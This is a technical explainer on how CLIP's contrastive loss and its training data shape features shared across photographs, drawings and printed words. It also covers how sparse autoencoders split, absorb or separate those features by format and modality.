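The contrastive loss determines how each training step should move an image's embedding. *Contrastive Vision-Language Pre-training with Limited Resources* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) derives the gradient of such a loss. Each image-caption similarity contributes to the gradient in proportion to the model's probability for that pair minus the correct value, which is 1 for a true pair and 0 for any other.

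CLIP's loss has two halves, so each pair has two probabilities. Write $p_{ij}$ for the probability of choosing caption $j$ for image $i$, and $q_{ij}$ for the probability of choosing image $i$ for caption $j$. Since $s_{ij} = \alpha\,u_i\cdot v_j$, the direction that lowers the loss fastest for the embedding $u_i$ is

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u_i} = \frac{\alpha}{2N}\left[(2 - p_{ii} - q_{ii})\,v_i \;-\; \sum_{j\neq i}(p_{ij}+q_{ij})\,v_j\right].$$

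The first term pulls the image towards its own caption, and the sum pushes it away from the other captions. In the earlier example batch of three pairs, the dog photo's own caption has a weight of 0.20, "a red car" has a weight of −0.36, and "tomato soup" has a weight of −0.03.

Every vector on the right-hand side is a caption embedding, and the pixels affect only the weights. (CLIP also rescales each embedding to length one, which cancels the part of the pull that points along $u_i$.) If a photograph, a logo and a word card have the same caption and similar weights, the loss pulls their embeddings the same way, however different the images look.

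A batch of six images shows this. It contains a photograph, a logo and a printed word for "dog", and the same three for "car". At the start of training the model can't tell the images apart, so every probability is 1/6. Suppose first that the captions name only the subject, and that "dog" and "car" have perpendicular embeddings of length one. Then suppose that the captions also name the format, so that each embedding is 0.8 times a subject direction plus 0.6 times a format direction. Leaving out the common factor $\alpha/N$, the pulls are:

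| Image | Captions name the subject | Captions name the subject and the format |
|---|---|---|
| dog photograph | 0.5 dog − 0.5 car | 0.4 dog − 0.4 car + 0.4 photo − 0.2 logo − 0.2 word |
| dog logo | 0.5 dog − 0.5 car | 0.4 dog − 0.4 car − 0.2 photo + 0.4 logo − 0.2 word |
| printed "dog" | 0.5 dog − 0.5 car | 0.4 dog − 0.4 car − 0.2 photo − 0.2 logo + 0.4 word |

When the captions name only the subject, the three pulls are identical. When the captions also name the format, any two of the pulls have a cosine similarity of 0.36, as they still point toward the same subject but also toward different formats.

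### Captions that preserve the format

The disagreement grows during training. Once the model can distinguish dogs from cars, only the captions of the dog logo and the dog card seriously compete with the dog photograph's own caption. If the model gives each of these three captions a probability of 1/3, the pull on the photograph is 0.4 photo − 0.2 logo − 0.2 word. The dog direction cancels out because all three captions contain it equally. CLIP therefore learns the subject by comparing dogs with other things, and learns the format by comparing different depictions of dogs. Keeping the format in the embedding helps CLIP match images to captions that contain phrases such as "a sketch of".

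If the three captions are identical, each image's pull towards its own caption and push away from the other two cancel exactly. The model can't reduce the loss by telling the images apart, so the loss allows all three to have the same embedding.

Training on captions can teach a model information that nobody intended it to learn. Cui and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model on a mixture of four public collections, which differ in image content and caption length. The embeddings formed three clusters, one for each of two collections and one shared by the other two, which resemble each other. When they filled each batch from a single collection, so that knowing the collection no longer helped the model match images with captions, the clusters moved closer together and retrieval improved.

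By the same argument, CLIP should group things that have similar captions. A photograph of a spaniel and a card with the word "dog" may well have similar captions on the web, but the caption of a pet-food logo showing a dog is more likely to name the brand than the animal. CLIP would then place the logo with the brand's name and products. A logo's brand is therefore often a better candidate for a cross-format feature than the object drawn in it.

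### Words in the training images

This explanation requires training images that contain words, with captions that repeat them. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so the best estimates of how common such images are come from public collections. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) used text-recognition software to find words in the images of three public collections, then compared those words with the captions. The last column allows for near matches because the software sometimes misreads a letter.

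| Collection | Images | Images that contain text | Caption words also in the image | With near matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 1,985 million | 54.6% | 15.4% | 30.5% |
| MMC4 | 527 million | 50.2% | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| CC12M | 9.2 million | 37.1% | 6.2% | 16.8% |

In LAION-2B, 664 million images contain at least one exact word from their caption, which is 33 per cent of all images and 61 per cent of those that contain text. Lin and colleagues write in their introduction that over 90 per cent of captions share a word with the image, but their own counts do not support this.

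Such pairs are probably more common in LAION-2B than on the web, because the dataset excludes pairs to which OpenAI's CLIP gave a similarity below 0.28, and matching text raises the similarity. Images with text had an average similarity of 0.336. Painting over the text lowered this to 0.297, while painting over random areas lowered it only to 0.326. CC12M was selected without CLIP, yet more than a third of its images contain text. The overlap is low in MMC4 partly because its texts are much longer than ordinary captions.

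A shared word doesn't show whether the image also depicts the thing. For *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) judged 500 LAION pairs by hand:

| What matches the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| the picture, in an image without text | 46.7% |
| the picture, in an image with unrelated text | 9.8% |
| both the picture and the text | 19.1% |
| only the text | 20.7% |
| neither | 3.7% |

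The image-caption pairs CLIP trains on can connect a word with its object in two ways. First, separate images of the word and the object can have similar captions. If a book cover titled "Dogs" and an unlabelled photograph of a dog are captioned alike, training moves their embeddings towards the same region. Second, a single image can show both the word and the object, such as a bottle of wine with "vintage" on the label and the caption "vintage wine".

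Captions can bring a printed word and photographs of the thing together even if the image encoder doesn't understand the word. If the encoder only transcribes the letters d-o-g into the embedding that the text encoder gives the string "dog", an image of the printed word will still end up near photographs of dogs, because their captions contain the same string. This is consistent with the finding in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* that the encoder can match a printed word with a photograph and also recognize nonsense strings.

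Images that show both the word and the object could make learning less efficient. Suppose the encoder can already identify the caption from the lettering, so that the correct match has a probability of 0.99 in both directions (image to caption and caption to image). The pull towards the caption then has a weight of only 0.02, compared with 1 if both probabilities were 0.5. A readable label therefore leaves little pressure to learn what the bottle looks like.

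Training experiments give mixed evidence on how much this matters. Lin and colleagues trained vision transformers on 12 million image-caption pairs each and tested them on ImageNet. Accuracy was 31.4 per cent after training on a random sample of LAION-2B, 37.0 per cent after training only on images without text, and 12.9 per cent after training only on images with text. In a smaller experiment with 3 million pairs and a convolutional model, training on images with text but no word from the caption gave 19.3 per cent, close to the 20.4 per cent for a random sample. Training on images that contained every word of their caption gave 1.2 per cent. Text in the images does little harm to accuracy unless it repeats the caption.

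Those sets of repeated captions include many images that contain only text, so they don't isolate images that show both the word and the object. Maini and colleagues examined the types separately and found that pairs with a matching picture and matching text were almost as useful for training as pairs with a matching picture alone. Pairs where only the text matched were as harmful as mislabelled ones. The encoder therefore seems to learn what the bottle looks like even when it could read the label.

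Lin and colleagues also tested whether CLIP's ability to read comes from its training images by training a model on 107 million LAION-2B pairs, with every image that had detected text removed. They then measured the similarity between pictures of single words and the same words as strings.

| Model | Training pairs | Similarity of printed word and string | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| without text in images | 107 million | 0.163 | 52.6% |
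| DataComp medium, unfiltered | 128 million | 0.268 | 17.6% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 400 million | 0.317 | 63.3% |
| OpenCLIP | 2 billion | 0.368 | 66.6% |

The comparison with the DataComp model is the most informative because the two training sets are of similar size. The DataComp model is far worse at recognizing objects but much better at matching printed words with strings, so reading depends on the text in the training images and does not simply improve with general ability. The remaining 0.163 is hard to interpret without the score for mismatched words, and the software also missed some of the text. This test compares printed words with strings, so it measures only half of the connection between a printed word and a photograph.

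### Training on controlled mixtures of formats

Web data can't show how much each format contributes, because photographs, drawings and words occur together. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on data mixtures they controlled. They started from captioned photographs and added images from DomainNet, a labelled collection of 345 classes in several formats: clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and quickdraw images (simple doodles). Half of their captions for these images used a general word, as in "an image of a lion", and half named the format, as in "a sketch of a lion".

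They tested every model on the same 15 classes, including lions, pizzas and saxophones, in one format at a time. The models had to choose among all 345 classes. The mixtures differed in what the model had seen:

- **Photographs only:** almost no drawings of any kind.
- **Other formats:** photographs and every added format except the one in the test.
- **Test format, other classes:** photographs, plus images in the test format of the 330 classes that were not in the test.
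- **Both:** photographs, all the other formats, and the 330 classes in the test format.
- **Both, plus test classes:** the same, with the 15 test classes in the test format as well.

The table gives the accuracy in per cent for a convolutional CLIP, averaged over three training runs.

| Training mixture | Clipart | Sketch | Painting | Quickdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| photographs only | 20.3 | 19.5 | 34.1 | 0.8 |
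| other formats | 27.4 | 30.1 | 33.8 | 4.8 |
| test format, other classes | 17.1 | 19.2 | 31.4 | 2.0 |
| both | 27.6 | 28.1 | 34.6 | 1.7 |
| both, plus test classes | 36.6 | 44.3 | 41.8 | 51.5 |

Training on a wider range of formats improved the model's recognition of clipart and sketches, even when the training data included no DomainNet images in the test format. It made little difference for paintings, which the photograph-only model already recognized best. Clipart and sketches were each the most useful addition for recognizing the other. Similar-looking formats therefore help each other, which does not follow from the gradient on the embeddings alone. The encoder has to compute the common direction from pixels, and it can do this for a new format only if its existing detectors respond to that format.

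Adding sketches of the other 330 classes did not help with sketches of the 15 test classes. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to associate sketches with the classes it had seen as sketches. When they replaced those sketches with sketches of things outside the 345 possible answers, accuracy rose from 28.1 to 36.9 per cent in the mixture with all formats. A model can therefore learn to treat a format as evidence for the wrong concept if training shows that format with only some concepts. If CLIP's training data contained printed words mainly for brands, CLIP might treat lettering itself as evidence for a brand.

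To see whether better recognition goes together with shared features, Kempf and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 4,096 features on the models' image embeddings. For each test class, they listed the most important features in each format and calculated how much the lists overlapped. They averaged the results over lists of 5, 10, 15 and 20 features. Compared with the photograph-only model, the overlap rose as follows:

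| Training mixture | Clipart | Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| other formats | +7.1 points | +4.1 points |
| both | +6.9 points | +3.4 points |

This is the most direct evidence that the mix of formats in the training data affects how many sparse autoencoder features the formats share. The 7.1-point increase is modest, equal to about 0.7 more shared features in a list of ten. The photographs used to train these models came from CC12M, which also contains many sketches and clipart. The photograph-only model had therefore seen other formats, which probably made the increase smaller. Kempf and colleagues did not make this comparison with the models in the accuracy table because the autoencoders for those models produced poor features.

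The overlap also doesn't show that the shared features respond to the specific concept. A feature for animals in general might respond to both lions and penguins in every format, and it would count towards the overlap for both. Testing the shared features on the grid of concepts and formats would settle this.

### Why doodles fail

Quickdraw is the exception among the formats. In the mixture that contained all formats but no doodles of the test classes, the model recognized 50.7 per cent of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles and 1.7 per cent of those from the test classes. It could process doodles, but training on photographs of lions didn't enable it to recognize a doodle of a lion.

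Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions because the doodles' embeddings formed a separate cluster, as expected from the gradient argument when captions contain words such as "doodle". They retrained the model with only general captions. The doodles' embeddings then mixed with those of the other formats, but accuracy fell to 46.2 per cent for classes the model had seen as doodles in training and 0.7 per cent for the test classes.

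This confirms that captions naming a format separate its images from those in other formats. It also shows that removing such captions is not enough to make the model recognize a concept across formats. The embeddings of doodles and photographs can overlap as groups even if the embedding of a lion doodle is far from that of a lion photograph.

For each class and format, Kempf and colleagues then identified the 10% of neurons in each layer that most affected the class score, and the three strongest inputs to each of those neurons. They scored the similarity of the resulting networks of neurons between formats on a scale from 0 to 1. Doodles had an average similarity of 0.218 with the other formats, compared with 0.246 for infographics and 0.266 to 0.281 for the rest. The intermediate representations of doodles were also the least similar to those of other formats.

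They conclude that a model generalizes across formats only if it processes them with shared intermediate features. The data fit this explanation, but quickdraw is a single case, and the causation could run the other way if doodles look too different for shared processing to develop. Either way, shared features in the final embedding don't imply shared features in earlier layers. An autoencoder on a middle layer may have separate dog features for photographs and doodles even when one on the last layer has a single feature for both.

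Printed words are even harder than doodles. A doodle of a lion has some of the lion's outline, but the letters l-i-o-n have none of it, so an encoder can't learn what the word means from photographs of lions alone. It has to learn the connection from captions or from images that show the word and the animal together. The study didn't test this with any of its mixtures, because its formats did not include single printed words.

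### Whether language is necessary

Stevens and colleagues attribute CLIP's cross-format features to its captions. They argue that CLIP can learn from captions which images belong together even when they look different, while DINOv2 has no such information. They found no good counterpart in DINOv2 to CLIP's features for Brazil or for accidents. Another CLIP feature responds to symbols of the United States, including a portrait of George Washington, but not to a portrait of Louis XIV of France.

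The training methods make this plausible. DINOv2 learns to give similar representations to altered versions of the same image, such as two crops of one photograph. This doesn't directly connect a photograph of a crash with a cartoon of another crash. But Stevens and colleagues present the role of language as a hypothesis, and their comparison can't isolate the effect of language because the two models also learned from different images.

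In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) removed that difference by training CLIP models and DINOv2-style models (Web-DINO) on the same two billion web images from the MetaCLIP collection. Only CLIP received the captions. They then connected each image encoder to the language model Llama-3 8B and trained the combination to answer questions about images, keeping the encoder fixed. The table shows average scores for encoders with about two billion parameters on four tests that involve reading text, charts or documents.

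| Encoder | Training images | Score on text and charts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | all | 36.1 |
| Web-DINO | all | 26.8 |
| Web-DINO | only the 50.3% that contain text | 33.2 |
| Web-DINO | only the 1.3% with charts, tables or documents | 40.4 |

Every encoder saw two billion examples, which meant repeating the smaller collections. With the same images, captions gave CLIP a nine-point advantage. Choosing images with more text removed most of that advantage, and using the collection of charts and documents reversed it. The largest Web-DINO model, with seven billion parameters, caught up with CLIP after eight billion examples without any such selection. DINOv2 therefore reads text poorly largely because of its training images and scale, which may also explain why it lacks cross-format features.

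These tests don't show that Web-DINO represents a printed word and its object alike. An encoder can preserve the shapes of letters without connecting them to anything, and the language model can learn to read them during the later training. Fan and colleagues offer somewhat stronger evidence by comparing image representations with a language model's representations of the captions. The two matched better when the encoder was trained on more images and more varied ones, although neither model had been adapted to the other. However, this comparison doesn't show whether the encoder represents a concept alike across formats.

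A model that learns only from images could connect a word with its object if both appear in the same picture. For example, one crop of a photograph might show the word "milk" on a carton and another the rest of the carton, and training would make the model represent the two crops more similarly. This could help explain why Gjølbye and colleagues found that DINOv3, which learns without captions, places the printed names of countries near those of their capitals. Training on crops would not connect a photograph with a drawing that never appears beside it, but a shared caption would.

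Such connections may need a label, but it doesn't have to be a sentence. Kempf and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on their mixtures, using class labels instead of captions. When they added all formats except the one in the test, accuracy rose from 17.6 to 30.8 per cent on clipart and from 15.0 to 27.4 per cent on sketches. The corresponding CLIP models reached 27.4 per cent on clipart and 30.1 per cent on sketches. A class label has the same effect as a caption that names only the subject, because it gives photographs and drawings a common target. But captions have a much larger vocabulary, which includes countries, brands and moods that no list of object classes contains.

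The contrastive form of the loss may not be essential either. Goh and colleagues also looked at an earlier experimental version of CLIP that learned to predict the caption one piece at a time, and its features seemed "pretty similar" to those of the contrastive models. They mention this only briefly and give no measurements, but it fits the explanation, because a model that predicts the word "dog" also needs to extract the same information from a photograph, a drawing and a printed word.

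The comparison by Stevens and colleagues would be fairer if it used autoencoders for Web-DINO and for the CLIP models trained on the same images. If both sets of autoencoders contained features that respond to a concept as a photograph, a drawing and a printed word, such features could form without captions. If only the CLIP autoencoders did, differences in training images could not explain the result.

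### Why the autoencoder would use one feature

Even if the encoder gives dogs a common direction in every format, a simple calculation shows that the sparsity penalty doesn't favour a single feature for that direction. Suppose every activation vector is the sum of a concept part of length 1 and a format part of length 0.5, with all these parts perpendicular to one another. A dog photograph is then $x = c_{\text{dog}} + 0.5\,f_{\text{photo}}$. With 1,000 concepts and five formats, there are 5,000 combinations.

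One possible dictionary has a feature for each concept and a feature for each format. It describes the photograph with the dog feature at 1 and the photo feature at 0.5, for an L1 cost of 1.5. Another dictionary has a feature for each combination, such as "dog photograph". That feature points along $x$ itself, so it needs only an activation of

$$\lVert x\rVert = \sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2} = 1.12.$$

| Dictionary | Features | L1 cost per image | Squared error |
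|---|---|---|---|
| separate concept and format features | 1,005 | 1.5 | 0 |
| one feature per combination | 5,000 | 1.12 | 0 |
| concept features only | 1,000 | 1 | 0.25 |

Only the dictionaries with concept features contain a cross-format feature for dogs, but the dictionary of combinations reconstructs each image perfectly with a lower sparsity penalty than the separate features. This is true for any length $r$ of the format part, not just 0.5, because separate features have a penalty of $1+r$ and a combined feature has a penalty of $\sqrt{1+r^2}$, which is always less. Training a TopK autoencoder similarly favors combined features when $k$ is small, since separate features use two of the $k$ places and a combined feature uses one.

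Concept features alone have the lowest L1 penalty, but they do not record the image's format. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.1$, their total loss is $0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35$, compared with 0.15 for separate features and 0.11 for combined ones. A heavier penalty does not give concept features a lower loss than combined ones. If the autoencoder can use only one feature for an image, the feature that points exactly along that image's vector always gives the lowest loss. Sparsity alone therefore does not make the autoencoder group images by concept.

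A limit on the size of the dictionary can produce cross-format features. With about 1,000 features, the autoencoder has room for only one combination of concept and format per concept. If each of these features points along the photograph, it can describe a drawing of the same thing only roughly, with a squared error of 0.45. Averaged over the five formats, and again with $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is about 0.45. The cross-format dictionary of 1,005 separate features is now clearly better, with a loss of 0.15. As the dictionary grows, the autoencoder has room for more combinations, and each one lowers the penalty by 0.38 every time it occurs. Common combinations should therefore be the first to get their own features, and a concept can end up split across several features.

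By this count, most autoencoders for CLIP are large enough for all the combinations. PatchSAE has nearly ten times as many features as the example needs, although it also has to represent things like colours, textures and backgrounds. The scarcity of some formats in its training images probably matters more than its size. If an autoencoder is trained on thousands of dog photographs but hardly any cards with the word "dog", a feature for the cards would barely reduce its training error.

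The feature for dog photographs may then also respond to the cards. It points along $c_{\text{dog}} + 0.5\,f_{\text{photo}}$, so its dot product is 1.12 with a dog photograph, 0.89 with a dog card and 0.22 with a photograph of a car. With an encoder offset of −0.3, its activation is 0.82 for the dog photograph, 0.59 for the card and zero for the car. The feature is cross-format even though the autoencoder learned it from photographs alone. If CLIP gave the dog photograph and the card no common direction, the dot product with the card would be zero, and the feature would not respond to it.

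How strongly the encoder represents the format also matters. If the format part has a length of 0.1 instead of 0.5, a concept feature alone leaves a squared error of only 0.01, and combined features have almost no advantage. Training captions that name only the subject tend to make the format part shorter, while captions such as "a sketch of a dog" tend to make it longer.

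## When a concept is split across several features

Feature splitting occurs when an autoencoder divides one concept among several narrower features. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it by comparing autoencoders of different sizes, where a broad feature in a small autoencoder becomes several more specific features in a larger one. Researchers reverse the split by grouping the features that belong to one concept and treating them as a unit.

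A sparse autoencoder can split a concept by kind or by format. If it splits "dog" by kind, it may have separate features for spaniels, poodles and terriers, each of which could still respond to photographs, drawings and printed names. A split by format could produce one feature for dog photographs and another for the printed word, and neither would be cross-format. In both cases, a researcher who tests a single feature will find that many relevant images don't activate it, and may wrongly conclude that CLIP itself represents those images separately from the ones that do.

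### Many features for one subject

One autoencoder from 2024, trained on CLIP's embeddings of 5 million pictures from LAION-2B, has many such near-duplicates. It has 81,920 features, 64 for each of the embedding's 1,280 dimensions. About 26 per cent are dead, which leaves 60,620. Around 60 fire for an average image, and the reconstruction explains 65 per cent of the variance.

The figure of 60 needs some caution because *Sparse CLIP* reports more than 10,000 active features per image for an autoencoder from the same project. The two figures may be for different autoencoders, though, since *Sparse CLIP* cites the description of an earlier version, trained on ImageNet.

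Several features seem to represent cats, and several others represent patterns. The developer argues that they are not redundant, because each captures a nuance of its subject. Sparser versions had more generic features and used fewer of them per subject, but reconstructed the embeddings less accurately. These observations come from inspecting features, not counting them. They are compatible with the earlier calculation, which assumed room for every combination of concept and format. That assumption fails here because five million varied pictures contain far more combinations than 81,920 features can cover, so if only a few features may fire at once, a generic one is often the best approximation available.

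To make the features easier to use, the developer regrouped them separately for each image. The method uses k-means to cluster the directions of all active features by angle, giving strongly active features more weight. It tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the largest number at which the activations in every cluster add up to at least a chosen threshold, typically 5 or 20.

Suppose a picture of a dog on a foggy lawn activates three dog features at 4, 3 and 3, two grass features at 4 and 3, and a fog feature at 6. With a threshold of 5, the features can form three clusters, with totals of 10, 7 and 6, but not four, because at least one cluster would total less than 5. With a threshold of 20, all the features end up in one cluster.

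This method can only group features that fire for the same picture. It would group a feature for dog photographs with one for the printed word "dog" only if a picture showed both and the two directions were similar. A researcher could instead combine features by hand and count the concept as present if any of them fires, but this makes false alarms more frequent. Five features that each fire wrongly on 5 per cent of images, independently, produce a false alarm on 23 per cent. A combined detector is also no evidence of a shared representation, since any two detectors can be combined this way. Evidence would have to come from something else the features have in common, such as similar directions or the same effect on CLIP's output.

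### Gaps in broad features

A broad feature may exist alongside narrow ones and still have gaps. If a dictionary contains both a dog feature and a spaniel feature, a spaniel should activate both. But the sparsity penalty is higher when two features fire than when one does, so training can favour a spaniel feature that includes the general dog direction, while the dog feature stays at zero. Researchers call this feature absorption. The dog feature then responds to every breed except spaniels, which looks like a gap in CLIP but is caused by the autoencoder.

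*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) demonstrates absorption on artificial data with known parent and child features, using 20-dimensional inputs and an autoencoder with 20 features. After ordinary training, the parent features do not fire when their children do. The same could happen with formats. A feature for the printed word "dog" could absorb the general dog direction, and the general dog feature would then not fire on cards showing the word.

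A concept can also be split across features within a single picture. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) reports that neighbouring patches of one object often activate different features, and that a feature's activation map can have holes inside the object. The paper attributes this to the training objective, which treats each patch as if its concepts were independent of those in surrounding patches.

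### Nested autoencoders

Matryoshka autoencoders use nested dictionaries to try to keep broad and narrow features together. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, training draws ten dictionary lengths at random for each batch, always including the full one. If the dog feature comes early in the dictionary and the spaniel feature comes late, a short version has only the dog feature to describe a spaniel, so leaving that feature at zero would increase the loss.

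*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* nests the number of active features instead. It reconstructs each embedding from the single strongest feature, then from the strongest two, four, eight and so on, and adds up the errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \alpha_i \lVert x - \hat{x}_i \rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the reconstruction from the $k_i$ strongest features, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of level $i$. According to the paper, small values of $k$ should capture coarse concepts, and larger ones should add detail.

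By the earlier calculation, the design that limits the length of the dictionary favours features shared across formats, while the design that limits only the number of active features does not. Neither paper tests this with photographs and printed words.

The hierarchical autoencoder reconstructs CLIP's embeddings very well. On ImageNet, the version that gives most weight to small $k$ leaves 0.7 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 17.2 per cent for a TopK autoencoder with $k = 64$. But its code is hardly sparse. On average, 17 per cent of its features fire for an image, and because the dictionary is eight times as wide as the embedding, that is more features than the embedding has dimensions.

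### Whether the same features return

If a split reflects CLIP's own structure, a second autoencoder trained from a different random start should reproduce it. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained five autoencoders with 4,096 features each on the same embeddings from SigLIP2, a relative of CLIP. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one, making the paired directions as similar as possible, and measured stability as the average cosine similarity of the pairs.

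The average stability was only 0.16. However, 512 features accounted for about 99 per cent of all activation, and their stability was 0.92. If the pairs stayed the same in both calculations, the remaining features averaged about 0.05, which means their directions were almost unrelated. Some of the rare features still had a clear meaning, such as yaks or Valentine's Day hearts. A cross-format feature for an everyday concept is therefore more likely to reappear than one for an obscure brand.

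Similar directions do not guarantee that two features do the same thing, because they may fire on different patches. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared what happens when one removes a feature and, separately, its closest match from another training run. Let $\delta$ be the change in the vision encoder's output after removing the feature, and $\delta'$ the change after removing its match. The error is

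$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2},$$

summed over 500 images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. Li also tested whether a weighted combination of features from the second autoencoder could replace the original feature, as one would expect if the second run had merely split it.

| Vision encoder | Features | Match passes | Combination passes | Passes in all four other runs |
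|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 13% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 43% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 72% | 58% |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches, so the passes are not accidental. The combinations did hardly better than single matches, which suggests that splitting explains few of the failures. For most features that fail to return, nothing in the second autoencoder reproduces their effect. Dictionary size also matters. With 6,144 features at layer 11 of DINOv2, 41 per cent of matches passed instead of 70 per cent. Li did not test CLIP and trained each autoencoder on only 4,000 images, so the percentages may differ for the autoencoders in the earlier sections.

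### Features for images and features for captions

A concept can also split between CLIP's image and text encoders, with one feature for pictures of dogs and another for captions about dogs. To study this, researchers train a single autoencoder on the final embeddings from both encoders.

Papadimitriou and colleagues measured how sparse autoencoder features respond to images and text in CLIP and three other models, using 600,000 embeddings of photographs and captions from COCO. Each feature's modality score is its average activation on images divided by the sum of its average activations on images and on text. A feature that fires only for images scores 1, one that fires only for text scores 0, and one that fires equally for both scores 0.5. In all four models the scores cluster at 0 and 1, and the features that fire most are almost all limited to one modality.

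It is surprising that some features fire only for images or only for text in a model trained to match images with captions, but the way an autoencoder selects features partly explains this. Suppose a dog photograph has a dot product of 0.34 with a feature's direction, a car photograph 0.22, the caption "a dog" 0.26 and the caption "a car" 0.14. The direction separates dogs from cars equally well in both modalities. But if the feature needs at least 0.30 to fire, it fires only for the dog photograph. In a TopK autoencoder, competition among features has the same effect as this threshold. Papadimitriou and colleagues found many features that fire for only one modality even though their directions barely distinguish images from text.

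Their Bridge score looks for the connections that remain. For feature $i$ on an image and feature $j$ on its caption, it is

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\, z_j^{\text{text}}\big]\,(d_i \cdot d_j).$$

The first factor is the average product of the two activations over matching pairs, and the second is the cosine similarity of the two directions. The next table gives invented scores for an image feature that activates on dogs.

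| Text feature | Average product of activations | Cosine similarity | Bridge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 3 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| wording found in most captions | 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| wolves | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Text features for common wording often activate on the same image-caption pairs as the image feature for dogs, but they point in different directions. The text feature for wolves points in a similar direction but seldom activates on the same image-caption pairs. Only the text feature for dogs both points in a similar direction and often activates on the same pairs. The Bridge scores for all pairs of features add up to the average dot product between the reconstructed embeddings of an image and its caption, so they show which features account for CLIP's ability to match images with captions.

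One feature often connects to several features in the other modality. For example, an image feature for surfboards connects to a cluster of text features for related descriptions. The score detects links between modalities that the modality score misses, but it is biased towards common features, because frequent and strong activations increase the average product.

### Whether the division comes from CLIP or the autoencoder

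Besides a threshold, another possible explanation is that a concept's image and text features point in different directions. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained separate autoencoders on image and text embeddings. For each of 65 kinds of object in COCO, they found the image feature and the text feature that best identified it. The cosine similarity of the two features' directions averaged 0.49, or an angle of about 61 degrees. Directions from two image autoencoders, or from two text autoencoders, were closer to each other.

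These directions are so far apart that a shared feature halfway between them can account for only about 74 per cent of the squared length of each. Lee and colleagues prove that, if concepts are sparse enough and the dictionary has room for two features per concept, reconstruction error is lowest when images and text have separate features. If the dictionary is too small, some directions must share a feature. The same trade-off applies to photographs and drawings.

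Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, argue that most of this splitting is avoidable. When they added a small reward for giving an image and its caption similar codes, most features fired for both. The explained variance for CLIP ViT-L/14 fell only from 79.3 to 78.7 per cent. The remaining single-modality features mainly recorded whether the input was an image or a text. Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that shared features account for the match between images and captions, and reject Papadimitriou and colleagues' explanation that pairs of single-modality features produce it.

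In tests on artificial data where a concept had the same direction in both modalities, the ordinary autoencoder recovered the true pattern of activations poorly, with a matching accuracy of 0.29. Adding the reward raised this to 0.52. When the directions differed, the reward made no difference, so it did not seem to create false shared features. On real embeddings, removing the single-modality features had little effect on retrieval in most models, but in ViT-B/32 it still reduced recall by 0.125.

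Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, change the sparsity penalty instead. For an image code $z$ and its caption's code $w$, the penalty is

$$\sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}.$$

The penalty is 2 when the image and the caption each activate a different feature at 1, but only 1.41 when they both activate the same feature at 1. With this penalty, and with random masking that hides the same features from both inputs, more features activated for both images and text. Accuracy at matching CIFAR-100 pictures with class names using only the sparse codes rose from 41.8 to 55.4 per cent. CLIP's original embeddings reach 68.7 per cent, so the sparse codes still lose much of the link between images and text.

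Kaushik and colleagues also prove that any fully divided dictionary for matching pairs can be turned into one whose codes overlap. But their construction adds one feature for every training pair, so a large collection would require millions of extra features. The theorem therefore shows that overlap is possible but doesn't establish that a compact dictionary of shared concepts exists.

These results are consistent with each other if CLIP represents a concept in images and text with related but different directions. An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct embeddings tends to learn separate features for these directions, but a small reward for sharing is enough to merge many of them. The number of shared features therefore depends partly on the training objective the researcher chooses, and is not enough on its own to determine how much CLIP's two encoders have in common.

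### A relative measure of modality

Another way of sorting features gives a more balanced picture, partly because of its definition. The Modality Dominance Score of Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, calculates a feature's image share separately for each pair of image and caption and averages the results:

$$R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|z_m^{\text{image}}|}{|z_m^{\text{image}}| + |z_m^{\text{text}}|}.$$

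Features that score more than one standard deviation above the average count as image-dominant, those more than one standard deviation below it as text-dominant, and the rest as cross-modal. By this measure, 82 per cent of the dimensions of CLIP's embedding are cross-modal, compared with 34 per cent of the features in an autoencoder.

The cut-offs depend on the other features in the same model, so they can hide a split between image-only and text-only features. If half the features in a dictionary fire only for images and score 1, and the other half fire only for text and score 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, which puts the cut-offs at 0 and 1. No feature scores outside that range, so the method would classify all of them as cross-modal.

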